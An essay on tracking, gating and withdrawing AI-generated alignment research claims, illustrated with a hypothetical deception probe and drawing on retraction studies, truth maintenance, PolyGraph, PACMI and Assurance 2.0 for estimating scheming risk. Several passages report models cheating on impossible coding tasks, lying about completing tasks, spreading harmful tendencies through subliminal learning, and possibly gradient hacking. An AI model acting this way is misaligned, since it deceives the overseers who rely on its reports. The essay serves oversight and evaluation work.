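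### A policy for the running example

A gate's strictness should depend on what the claim will be used for. Each SLSA level has an intended use, from test builds on a developer's own machine at Level 0 to most software releases at Level 3. A laboratory could likewise assign a use to each of the four grades described earlier, where 1 means a reading, 2 a rerun and 3 a replication.

| Use | Status that suffices | C1 (inherited grade 1) | C6 (inherited grade 2) |
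| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning an experiment | Any grade, with the label shown beside the claim | Allowed | Allowed |
| Building on the claim | Grade 2, and a pass on the test in its "disproved if" line | Refused | Allowed if it has passed that test |
| Citing it in a safety assessment | As above, but grade 3, from checkers who had no part in the work, for the current version and for M2 | Refused | Refused until another team replicates the audit |

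The first row has to be lenient, because nobody could raise C1's status if the gate stopped people from planning experiments on it. The second row would have prevented the most damage in the example, because the team behind C3 couldn't have measured deception with the probe until the probe had passed the equal-length test.

Under this policy, C5 can't go into the assessment yet, because its best support is the audit, which nobody has replicated. The assessment could still report the audit's result as unreplicated, as long as it doesn't use that result to conclude that the risk is low.

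The third row should apply only to reassuring claims. If an agent reports that M2 lies to its users, the people assessing M2 need to know at once, even if nobody has checked the report. Blocking the report would mean treating the lack of a check as evidence of safety.

People under deadline pressure will also want exceptions. Letting a named person override the gate, with the reason on record, is probably better than having authors work around it. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and no experiment has established which grade is enough for which decision.

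### How readers respond to labels

A gate controls what goes into an assessment, but not what its authors remember. They may have read C1 on an internal forum months earlier, and researchers often keep citing papers after they are retracted. An unvalidated claim's influence therefore depends heavily on how labels affect readers' beliefs.

Labelling only the bad claims can make the others more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with the control group, these participants found the marked headlines somewhat less accurate and the unmarked ones, including the false ones, more accurate.

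This can be a perfectly rational inference. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine 40% of them and never make mistakes. The chance that a headline without a warning is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

The missing warning has raised the reader's confidence above 50%, although nobody may have checked that headline. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Marking some true headlines "TRUE" removed the effect and even slightly reversed it. Readers could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. For research claims, the equivalent is writing "not attempted" beside every missing check, as C1's label does. If a laboratory marks only the claims that have failed, readers may assume that C1 has passed.

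Labels for AI-generated content seem to have a similar but smaller side effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany a set of Instagram-style posts. Labels reduced people's belief that the events in AI-generated images had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and increased belief in the unlabeled images by about a fifth of that amount.

Readers also respond inconsistently to origin labels. In two experiments with 11,044 participants, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling an image as AI-generated reduced belief in the accompanying post even when the post was true. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that disclosing AI authorship made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce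 their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling public policy messages didn't make them less persuasive.

These studies tested members of the public on news, images and policy arguments. None tested researchers reading a detailed label on a technical claim, who may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to show the validation status prominently rather than rely on the word "AI" to make readers careful enough.

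### Claims that become training data

Language models also learn from research papers, but training doesn't store labels with the claims a model learns. A model trained on a paper containing C1 may later state C1 from memory. The methods for carrying labels through a model can't help in that case, because they track only what is in the prompt.

Removing doubtful statements from the training data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way. When the numbers came from a model trained to write insecure code, the copy sometimes gave violent or otherwise harmful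 answers to ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started with different parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start with the same parameters and certain other conditions hold, a small training step on one model's output moves the second model closer to the first, whatever the output is about.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a few places in the text where models with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those places from training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

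In these experiments, models passed on preferences and behaviour, not research findings, so the results don't show that a model could learn C1 from unrelated text. But they matter for a laboratory that trains new models on its agents' papers and logs. If agent A turns out to be untrustworthy, deleting its false claims might leave its tendencies in the remaining text, and reading that text might not reveal them. The laboratory could instead use the origin field to exclude everything that agent A's model version wrote, including claims that passed every check.

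## Withdrawing a claim and what was built on it

A gate can keep C1 out of future assessments, but papers, summaries and decisions may already depend on C1 when somebody finds the flaw in D1. Withdrawal means removing the claim and re-examining everything built on it. Journals retract papers to declare that readers should no longer rely on them, but the work built on those papers is rarely re-examined.

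### Retraction in the human literature

Researchers cite retracted papers more often than they used to. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 biomedical papers that cited already retracted work in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. The total number of biomedical papers less than tripled in that time, although there were also many more retracted papers to cite by 2024.

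Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 212 of 397 randomly sampled retracted papers (53%) were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation. The share is higher in some fields. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found citations after retraction for 462 of 515 papers (90%).

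A late citation can be harmless, for instance in an article about fraud. Gracia confirmed how 24 late citations used the retracted paper. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. The check missed its accuracy target, so these citations are only examples and don't establish a rate.

The damage from retracted studies is easiest to measure in medicine, where systematic reviews collect the trials on a question and often combine their results in a meta-analysis. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included them in meta-analyses. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, the retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of the affected meta-analyses and its statistical significance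 in 16.0%. Most of the conclusions would thus stand without the retracted trials, but readers can't know which ones until someone rechecks them, and only 5% of the reviews were corrected.

Telling authors that they have cited a retracted article has done little to reduce new citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 16,000 retracted articles. For half of them, an automated system sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited the articles. A year later, the two halves were gaining new citations at almost the same rate. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% hadn't known about the retractions. One likely reason the emails had little effect is that they went to people who had already cited the article, while the next citation often comes from somebody else.

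In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tried to get 86 reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials corrected by emailing their authors. About half had findings that would probably change without the trials. Emailing three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but it didn't lead to more corrections. After a year, only nine publications had a correction.

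Retractions also come late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes an analysis of 172 trials published by one nutrition researcher. Citations peaked four to five years after publication, and the journals' notices appeared after five years on average. Neither retractions nor milder warnings had a meaningful effect on citations, though one researcher's papers may not be typical.

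These results suggest that a laboratory shouldn't rely on sending notices. Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend that publishers check for retracted references before publication, which amounts to a gate. Avenell and colleagues want every publication that cites a retracted trial to be marked until its authors resolve the problem. This would propagate the retraction automatically, but only to publications that cite the trial directly. Cochrane, a major publisher of systematic reviews, has started to do something similar by tagging retracted studies in its trial database and adding steps for handling retractions that come after a review is published.

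### Retracted papers in AI answers

AI systems have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. Without web access, the models classified between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers on papers in good standing.

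AI tools that search the literature don't necessarily flag retracted papers. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. None of the three tools built for research did so for any paper. When the questions asked only for an overview of the topic, the tools used the retracted paper without a warning in 13% to 53% of cases.

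MIT Technology Review ran a similar test, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. When asked questions based on 21 retracted papers, the research tool Consensus used 18 of them and Elicit used five, and neither mentioned a retraction. However, aarontay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that Elicit and several "deep research" tools did flag one well-publicised retraction. These tests mostly cover models and tools from 2025, so the newest systems may do better.

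The text AI systems learn from and retrieve often lacks retraction notices. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers and doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, says that an automated researcher can generate and evaluate hundreds of hypotheses before a retraction arrives.

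Models do use a paper's status when they can see it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, mostly from EU laws, and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The test was easy because the labels nearly gave away the answer, but the result suggests that attaching the status to the text is worthwhile.

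### Truth maintenance

A label on C1 leaves open what happens to C5. Computer scientists worked out how to handle this in the 1970s for programs that reason from premises. In Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* (1979), the program stores each belief with its justifications, which are sets of other beliefs that support it. A belief is *in* if every member of at least one set is in, and *out* only when every set has lost a member.

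A belief marked "out" may still be true. The program keeps the belief and its justifications, so if a lost premise returns, the program can restore the belief without anyone repeating the reasoning.

Because beliefs can support each other in a circle, the safe procedure is to first remove every belief that depends on the withdrawn premise. The program then restores each belief that has a complete support set among the beliefs currently held, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

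Here is what happens when the laboratory withdraws C1:

| Claim | Rests on | If the audit used its own tests | If the audit used the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2: the probe works on M2 | C1 | Out | Out |
| C3: the training reduces deception | C1 | Out | Out |
| C4: M2 rarely deceives | C2 and C3 | Out | Out |
| C6: the audit finds little deception | The auditors' tests | In | Out |
| C5: the risk is low | C4 or C6 | In | Out |

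C5 can stand only if the audit didn't use the probe. Even then, only one of its two supporting arguments remains, and the person who signed it should be told.

In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that stores, for each belief, every set of starting assumptions that is enough to support it. For C5, these are the sets worked out earlier, {C1, s2, s3, s4} and {s6}, where each s is a step. If the auditors used the probe, the second set becomes {C1, s6}. To withdraw C1, the software removes every set that contains it, and C5 stays in if any set is left. The head of review can run the same calculation before deciding on a withdrawal, to see which claims would lose their support.

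However, the software can't choose what to withdraw. The fault is in D1, so if the laboratory withdraws only C1, a second probe trained on D1 keeps its status. It would be better to look up every claim that used D1 and judge each one, since some, like C1a, are still true.

Working backwards from a false conclusion to its source is harder still. Suppose users regularly catch M2 deceiving them. C4 is then false, so at least one of its premises or steps must be wrong, but the record doesn't show which. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of belief revision, describes the principle of minimal change, giving up as few beliefs as possible. Following it exactly can take impractically long in large systems. In research, the smallest change may also be the wrong one, and a new test of the probe would do more to locate the error than any general rule.

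### PolyGraph's receipts

Doyle's method needs a correct list of justifications. A program that reasons by fixed rules can produce one automatically, but a language model can't. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) presents PolyGraph, which makes the model write the list and then tests whether the list is correct.

Choudhary had Claude Sonnet read the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of which journals had really retracted, and build a knowledge graph, a network of facts that other AI agents can search. The graph had four kinds of items:

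- 2,784 claims taken directly from the abstracts;
- 165 merges, each stating that two names refer to the same thing;
- 21,373 further facts that follow from the claims and merges by fixed logical rules;
- 59 summaries of groups of related items.

Each item gets a *receipt* when it is made. The receipt lists one or more support sets of statements from the abstracts, each supposedly enough to support the item by itself. After a retraction, ordinary code keeps an item if at least one of its sets contains nothing withdrawn. Checking the whole graph this way took at most 21 milliseconds, without further calls to the model.

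To test the receipts, Choudhary deleted the withdrawn evidence and, for every merge and summary whose receipt mentioned any of it, asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest. A merge or summary counts as alive if at least four of the answers are yes, dead if at most one is, and undecided otherwise.

Choudhary tried two kinds of withdrawal. The first removed the 61 retracted papers. The second removed every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound, whichever paper it came from. This resembles withdrawing every claim that treats the probe's score as a measure of deception. The table shows how often the receipts matched the test.

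| Receipt | Papers retracted | Relation revoked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For a merge | 68% | 85% |
| For a summary, one list for the whole text | 33% | 36% |
| For a summary, one list per sentence | 100% | 88% |

Receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, and every error kept something that should have been removed. The errors occurred because the format puts a summary's sources in a single list and treats them as alternatives. Suppose one sentence of a summary says that the probe detects deception in M1, and another says that asking M1 the same question twice exposes many of its lies. The first relies on the paper containing C1, and the second on a replicated paper. When C1 is withdrawn, the software finds the replicated paper intact and keeps both sentences.

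With one list per sentence, the software can delete the first sentence and keep the second. In the experiment, this kept 33 of the 35 affected summaries in shortened form. Using one list per sentence also led the model to write 857 sentences averaging seven words, where it had previously written 181 averaging 16. The shorter sentences may be less pleasant to read, but they are close to the separately checkable claims that labels need anyway.

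The two-thirds figure comes from few cases, since only six summaries in the first test and 22 in the second had a clear verdict. In ten further tests that removed random papers, 41% of 109 receipts for whole summaries were wrong. The error rate varied with the model and subject, but it was higher for summaries than for merges in both subjects Choudhary tested, cancer research and court opinions.

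Choudhary then ran 300 searches and counted how many returned a dead item among the first ten results.

| Cleanup | Papers retracted | Relation revoked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only the claims taken directly from withdrawn text | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow all receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The second row shows the usual practice today, which barely helps because most of the contamination is in what the model built on the claims. Following the receipts, even the unreliable ones, removes nearly all of the contamination. The last row shows a method based on the test results, which uses the receipts for merges and ignores those for whole summaries. With this method, searches still found 99.8% to 99.9% of what a perfect cleanup would have returned.

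Receipts made up about a quarter of the text the model wrote while building the graph, at a cost of roughly $0.30. The same kind of test would suit the evidence tags in *ScientistOne*.

### Why rebuilding doesn't replace receipts

It might seem simpler to discard the graph and build a new one without the retracted papers. But a language model gives different answers each time it runs. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, 29,475 items appeared in only one of the two versions, and the versions had no summary in common. Leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248 items. (That number is smaller presumably because the system reused stored answers wherever its input hadn't changed.)

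Rebuilding the graph would remove the retracted text. People who relied on the old graph need to know which conclusions fell because of the retraction, but comparing the two graphs wouldn't distinguish these from conclusions that changed by chance. The laboratory would also lose most of its reviewers' approvals, because each applies to a particular item and most items would be new. Rebuilding would work for a system that always gives the same output for the same input.

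### What the test measures

The test with deleted evidence shows what the model would still write, which can differ from what the remaining sources support. A model may state C1 from memory after the paper is deleted, and the test would then count C1 as still supported. The 0.4% figure has the same weakness because it relies on this test to identify contaminated search results.

Choudhary looked for this effect by asking about merges without showing the model its earlier conclusion. The model then accepted more of them, apparently because it judged from the names and its prior knowledge. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with more than 90% of the original verdicts, but it could have the same prior knowledge. The direct solution is for people to read the remaining sources and judge whether they support each item. This would be feasible because only 82 merges and summaries are affected,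 but nobody has done it.

For C1, a laboratory can use the model's answers to predict what its agents will keep saying, but it has to look at the auditors' data to find out whether C5 still has support.

### PACMI's cascading invalidation

PolyGraph deletes items, which is a problem if someone later needs to know what the laboratory used to believe. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, instead give each entry in an agent's memory one of four states: *active*, *needs verification*, *historical only* or *superseded*.

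In their example, an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms, concludes that the hotel suits the trip, and decides to book it. Then it learns that the hotel is full. The first memory becomes superseded, the conclusion it supported needs verification, and the decision based on that conclusion becomes historical only. The original text stays in memory, so the agent can still explain why it chose that hotel.

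Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with six memories each. Each case had one question about the present, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumed the old information still held. PACMI made three errors in 300 answers, and the best of five other methods made 29. All of that difference came from the questions with a false assumption. A method that rewrote old memories in place got only 42% of the questions about the past right, because it had erased the answers.

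Removing the cascade had little effect on the answers. Errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the separate step that checks a question for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, and PACMI got half of the 100 misleading questions wrong. The test may understate the cascade's value, because with only six memories the model nearly always saw the new information anyway. In a laboratory's records, someone reading C4 might never come across the report about D1.

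PACMI and PolyGraph leave different parts of the problem unsolved. Wang and colleagues entered the links between memories by hand, so their results don't show whether a model can record them correctly, which Choudhary tested. PACMI also has no rule for alternative support and downgrades any entry with a path from the withdrawn one, so C5 would need verification even if the audit were flawless. PolyGraph would keep C5 without requiring anyone to recheck it. For a safety assessment, PACMI's approach is probably better, provided the notice mentions the intact audit.

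### Deleting too much or too little

The simplest cautious policy is to delete everything that drew on the withdrawn source. In Choudhary's test, this left no contaminated searches and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the results worth keeping, so the receipts saved less than one might expect. The loss would be larger where conclusions usually have several sources. In the medical example, this policy would delete every affected meta-analysis, although more than 90% kept the same direction of effect.

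*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for agents that rejoin a team after its plans have changed. In one test, starting with an empty memory lost all the valid information, while restoring the full old memory also brought back the outdated information. Their system, which checks each item when an agent rejoins, kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the outdated information.

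It did worse when no message said that the old information was wrong, for example when a changed destination made a train booking useless. With two of the three models tested, it rejected only about half of these outdated items. Research has many such cases. A new paper might show that deceptive answers tend to be longer than honest ones without mentioning D1 or C1, and no retraction notice would follow.

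Which error is worse depends on the claim, as it did at the gate. Wrongly keeping a reassurance like C5 is worse than wrongly deleting it, and the reverse is true for a warning. In both cases the laboratory can suspend the claim. The gate then stops people from relying on it as reassurance, its text and history stay readable, and a named person has to decide what happens next.

### Decisions already taken

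Updating a record doesn't undo what people have already done based on it. The retracted trials described earlier distorted 68 systematic reviews whose evidence went into 157 clinical guideline documents. Correcting a guideline changes future treatment but not the treatment patients have already received.

Suppose the laboratory finds the flaw in D1 three months after releasing M2:

| What happened because of C1 | What the software can do | What remains for people |
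| --- | --- | --- |
| Other teams published C3 and C4 | Mark both as unsupported | Measure deception in another way |
| Somebody signed C5 | Suspend C5 and alert the signer | Decide whether the audit is enough |
| The laboratory trained M2 to lower its probe score | Nothing | Retrain M2 from an earlier version |
| The laboratory released M2 | List the release as a decision that used C5 | Restrict M2 or take it offline |
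| A team dropped a rival method | Nothing, unless the team recorded why | Consider restarting the work |

The second column is possible only if the dependency graph includes decisions as well as claims. Each decision needs an entry with its owner, its date and the claims it was based on. PACMI's *historical only* state suits the entry, because the release did happen and later investigators will want to know the reasons. But the state could also make an urgent problem look resolved. The entry should stay open until somebody has decided what to do about M2, which is still running.

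M2 may also have spent those three months helping to assess its successor. Its claims about the successor don't use C1 as a premise, so the laboratory wouldn't find them by using Doyle's rule or a receipt. If M2 turns out to be deceptive, the laboratory has to search the origin field for everything M2 wrote and check it again.

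## Judging a body of evidence whose errors are shared

Withdrawal begins when somebody finds a flaw, but a safety assessment also has to allow for undiscovered flaws, and a single one can affect many of the papers it relies on. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

### Work that reviewers judge badly

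The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task does not, though people may still judge it well. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but nearly anyone can recognise one in a photo. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

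Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers have to infer alignment from proxies. Even work that looks clear-cut can depend on these tasks. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret the responses.

Training can then make the agent's mistakes harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, but not the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

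Models do produce false results on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from spring 2026 showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such a task 29% of the time. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that later errors will be harder to catch than human ones is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than measurement.

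### Ten favourable papers

An assessment can also be wrong when every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, in which training makes a language model play one of the characters it learned from text. The example has no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

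Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the chance that M2's successor, M3, is scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each favourable result is twice as likely if M3 isn't scheming. If the results are independent, each one halves the odds:

1/4 × 1/2¹⁰ = 1/4,096, or about 0.02%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would come out favourable whether or not M3 is scheming. To keep the sum simple, assume that a model that isn't scheming always gets a favourable result, and that a scheming one gets it half the time if the theory is right. The chance of ten favourable results from a scheming model is then

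0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2¹⁰ = 0.101

and the chance that M3 is scheming, given those results, is

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.5%

This is about a hundred times the first answer. Adding papers of the same kind hardly changes it:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% doubt about the shared theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
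| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Adding more such papers can never bring the last column below 2.4%. Adding one paper that is no stronger than the others but doesn't depend on the theory would cut the 2.5% to 1.2%. Testing the theory until the doubt about it fell to 1% would cut the 2.5% to 0.3%.

A long run of favourable results can even be a bad sign. Suppose that when the theory is right, a model that isn't scheming gets a favourable result 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time, so each result is still twice as likely if M3 isn't scheming. But ten favourable results out of ten would be unlikely if the theory were right and certain if it were wrong, so the run is evidence against the theory. The chance that M3 is scheming is 11% after ten favourable papers and rises to 18% after twenty.

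Discounting each AI-generated paper separately doesn't solve the problem when agents can produce papers in any quantity. Readers may already do this because they trust such papers less. Suppose they treat each result as only 1.2 times more likely if M3 isn't scheming than if it is. Ten papers then leave a 3.9% chance of scheming, which is reasonable. But fifty papers leave 0.003%, while the doubt about the theory would still leave 2.4%.

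### Three sources of shared error

Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why research results may share errors. AI agents share weights, training data and training methods, and those trained against the same reward model (a model that scores their output during training) inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too, as physicists did about the aether. The research process also relies on common assumptions, methods and concepts.

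The evidence of shared errors is strongest for the agents. The comparison of checkers and authors showed that different companies' models often share errors, and this also seems to hold for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two models with unrelated forecasts near 50% would also have highly correlated errors.

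*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at which wrong answer each model chose. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident, so checking for low confidence wouldn't have exposed the error. The sample is small, and some of the questions may be faulty.

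Shared errors can also be hard to detect, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when comparing them two at a time shows no dependence. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, but knowing two of them is enough to determine the third.

The pattern of errors can also change suddenly. Many papers may not account for gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. If M3 learns to do this, all the conclusions that relied on leaving it out could become wrong at the same time.

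### What labels add

Labels record part of each source of shared error:

| Source | What the labels record | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | The model versions of author and checker | Similarities between models that look unrelated |
| Reviewers | Who made each check | Beliefs that the reviewers share |
| Research process | Common data, probes and stated assumptions | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

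Somebody could give the theory shared by the ten papers its own identifier, say F, and treat it as a claim with its own label. A search for everything that rests on F would then return all ten papers, and whoever assesses M3 could count the doubt about F only once. If the papers instead described the theory in different words, the search might miss some of them.

A laboratory that compares the model versions recorded in its labels would miss much of the overlap in the models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models agreed more on their errors if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But these features and the models' accuracy together explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement.

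Unwritten assumptions are a harder problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks used data from years when American house prices had mostly risen to estimate how often mortgages would default together. Even a complete and accurate record of the data and calculations wouldn't have fixed this, because it would have left out the assumption that prices would keep behaving as they had.

Labels also can't show how much a proxy reveals about alignment. Even if C3 has passed every check on its label, readers must judge separately how much they can infer about deception after release from a lower probe score. If everyone makes that judgement badly, recording who made it and when doesn't improve it.

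### Assurance 2.0

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to combine many kinds of evidence about one system. Many write a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, and those claims support the claim that the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the safety case proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby (2020).

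In Assurance 2.0, evidence counts only if it helps distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. High scores on D1 are about as likely if the probe responds to length as if it responds to deception, so as evidence for C1 they rate close to 0. If a pass on the equal-length test has a 90% chance when C1 is true and a 10% chance when it is false, that pass rates 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers in this formula. The benefit comes from asking how likely the result would have been if the claim were false, which is also the right thing to ask about a proxy.

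Assurance 2.0 also requires an active search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. One way to find them is to have a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. Such a team might well question F, since disproving it would weaken ten papers at once.

The confidence that two arguments justify together depends on how much they overlap. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which each of two arguments justifies 49% confidence in a conclusion. Together they justify 74% if they are independent, 49% if one merely repeats the other, and 98% if they remove entirely different doubts. A dependency graph helps place a pair of arguments in that range by showing what they share. Two arguments that use the same probe, for example, probably belong nearer the bottom.

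For more complicated cases, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect which others and a table of probabilities for each. A network for the ten papers would have one node for whether M3 is scheming, one for whether F is right, and one for each of the ten results, with arrows from the first two nodes to every result. With the numbers above, software would compute the same 2.5%.

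The software can then show which inputs matter. Increasing the doubt about F from 1% to 30% raises the chance of scheming from 0.3% to 7%. Doubling the number of papers barely changes that chance, so the laboratory should spend its next month on F.

Software can't derive such a network from an ordinary safety argument, because the argument doesn't show how its parts depend on each other. A dependency graph would supply some of the missing arrows, including those from F to the ten papers. People would still have to add arrows for unrecorded dependencies and estimate the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a credible full set of estimates is rare.

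A badly built network can be worse than no network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one. In one example, a system counted as safe because its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A network that gave F too little weight would fail in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic and the defeaters first, and calculate confidence only if the argument holds up.

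In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on part of an argument that an AI system can't help criminals with cyberattacks. That part had seven necessary components, so 95% confidence in it would have required 99.3% confidence in each, which they thought would be very hard to justify. They still found the exercise useful because making the estimates can improve the argument.

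The estimates came from language models playing the part of a panel of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the models are likely to share errors, so their agreement may be only weak evidence that the estimates are correct.

### Condensing the research

Another approach is to reduce the amount of evidence that anyone has to combine. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the whole collection found. If the agent picked out the most important papers instead, the assessment would depend on its choice. A second agent would read only the new research and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the first agent's score, and developers could train the first agent to raise that score. People would then have only a few outputs to check and fewer correlations to work out.

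But the score measures agreement with the original papers, not truth. If all ten papers contain the claim F, a condensed version that also contains it makes their conclusions easy to predict. An experiment that disproved F would be the most valuable thing to include, but it could lower the score. The benefit would have to come from the human checks, which can be much more thorough for three outputs than for 3,000.

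Condensing also discards details that somebody may need later. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, studied this for agents that shorten a text to answer one question. On a reading test with a quarter of the text left, keeping only the sentences that a model judged necessary gave accuracy on that question 11.4 percentage points higher than random deletion. On later questions about the same text, no method that chose sentences for the first question did detectably better than deleting sentences at random, but a method that ignored the question and removed single words did 12.5 points better than random deletion.

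These were short texts rather than collections of research, and Bowkis and colleagues report no test of their proposal. But the same thing could easily happen to D1, because a summary written to predict that the probe works need not mention how long the answers were. The condensed outputs should therefore link to the original papers and their labels.

### Easier searches and false confidence

The best argument for tracking is that it makes shared assumptions searchable. Someone who doubts an assumption can find the papers that depend on it without reading the whole collection, and reviewers can start with the untested assumptions that support the most papers.

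The experiments on withdrawal support part of this argument. In Choudhary's test, following recorded dependencies removed nearly all the contaminated search results after a retraction. But that test began with a known fault, and nobody seems to have measured whether labels help people find a shared flaw they don't yet suspect. An experiment suggested by Bowkis and colleagues could be adapted to measure this. In it, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. Giving labels to only half of the searching teams would show whether the labels help.

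The most serious worry is that a long list of passed checks will make people too confident. Some safety engineers summarise an argument by counting how many of its known doubts they have resolved, such as nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much each resolved doubt should raise confidence. The unresolved doubt may matter more than the other nine together, and the count leaves out doubts nobody has listed. All ten papers could pass every check on their labels while F remained untested.

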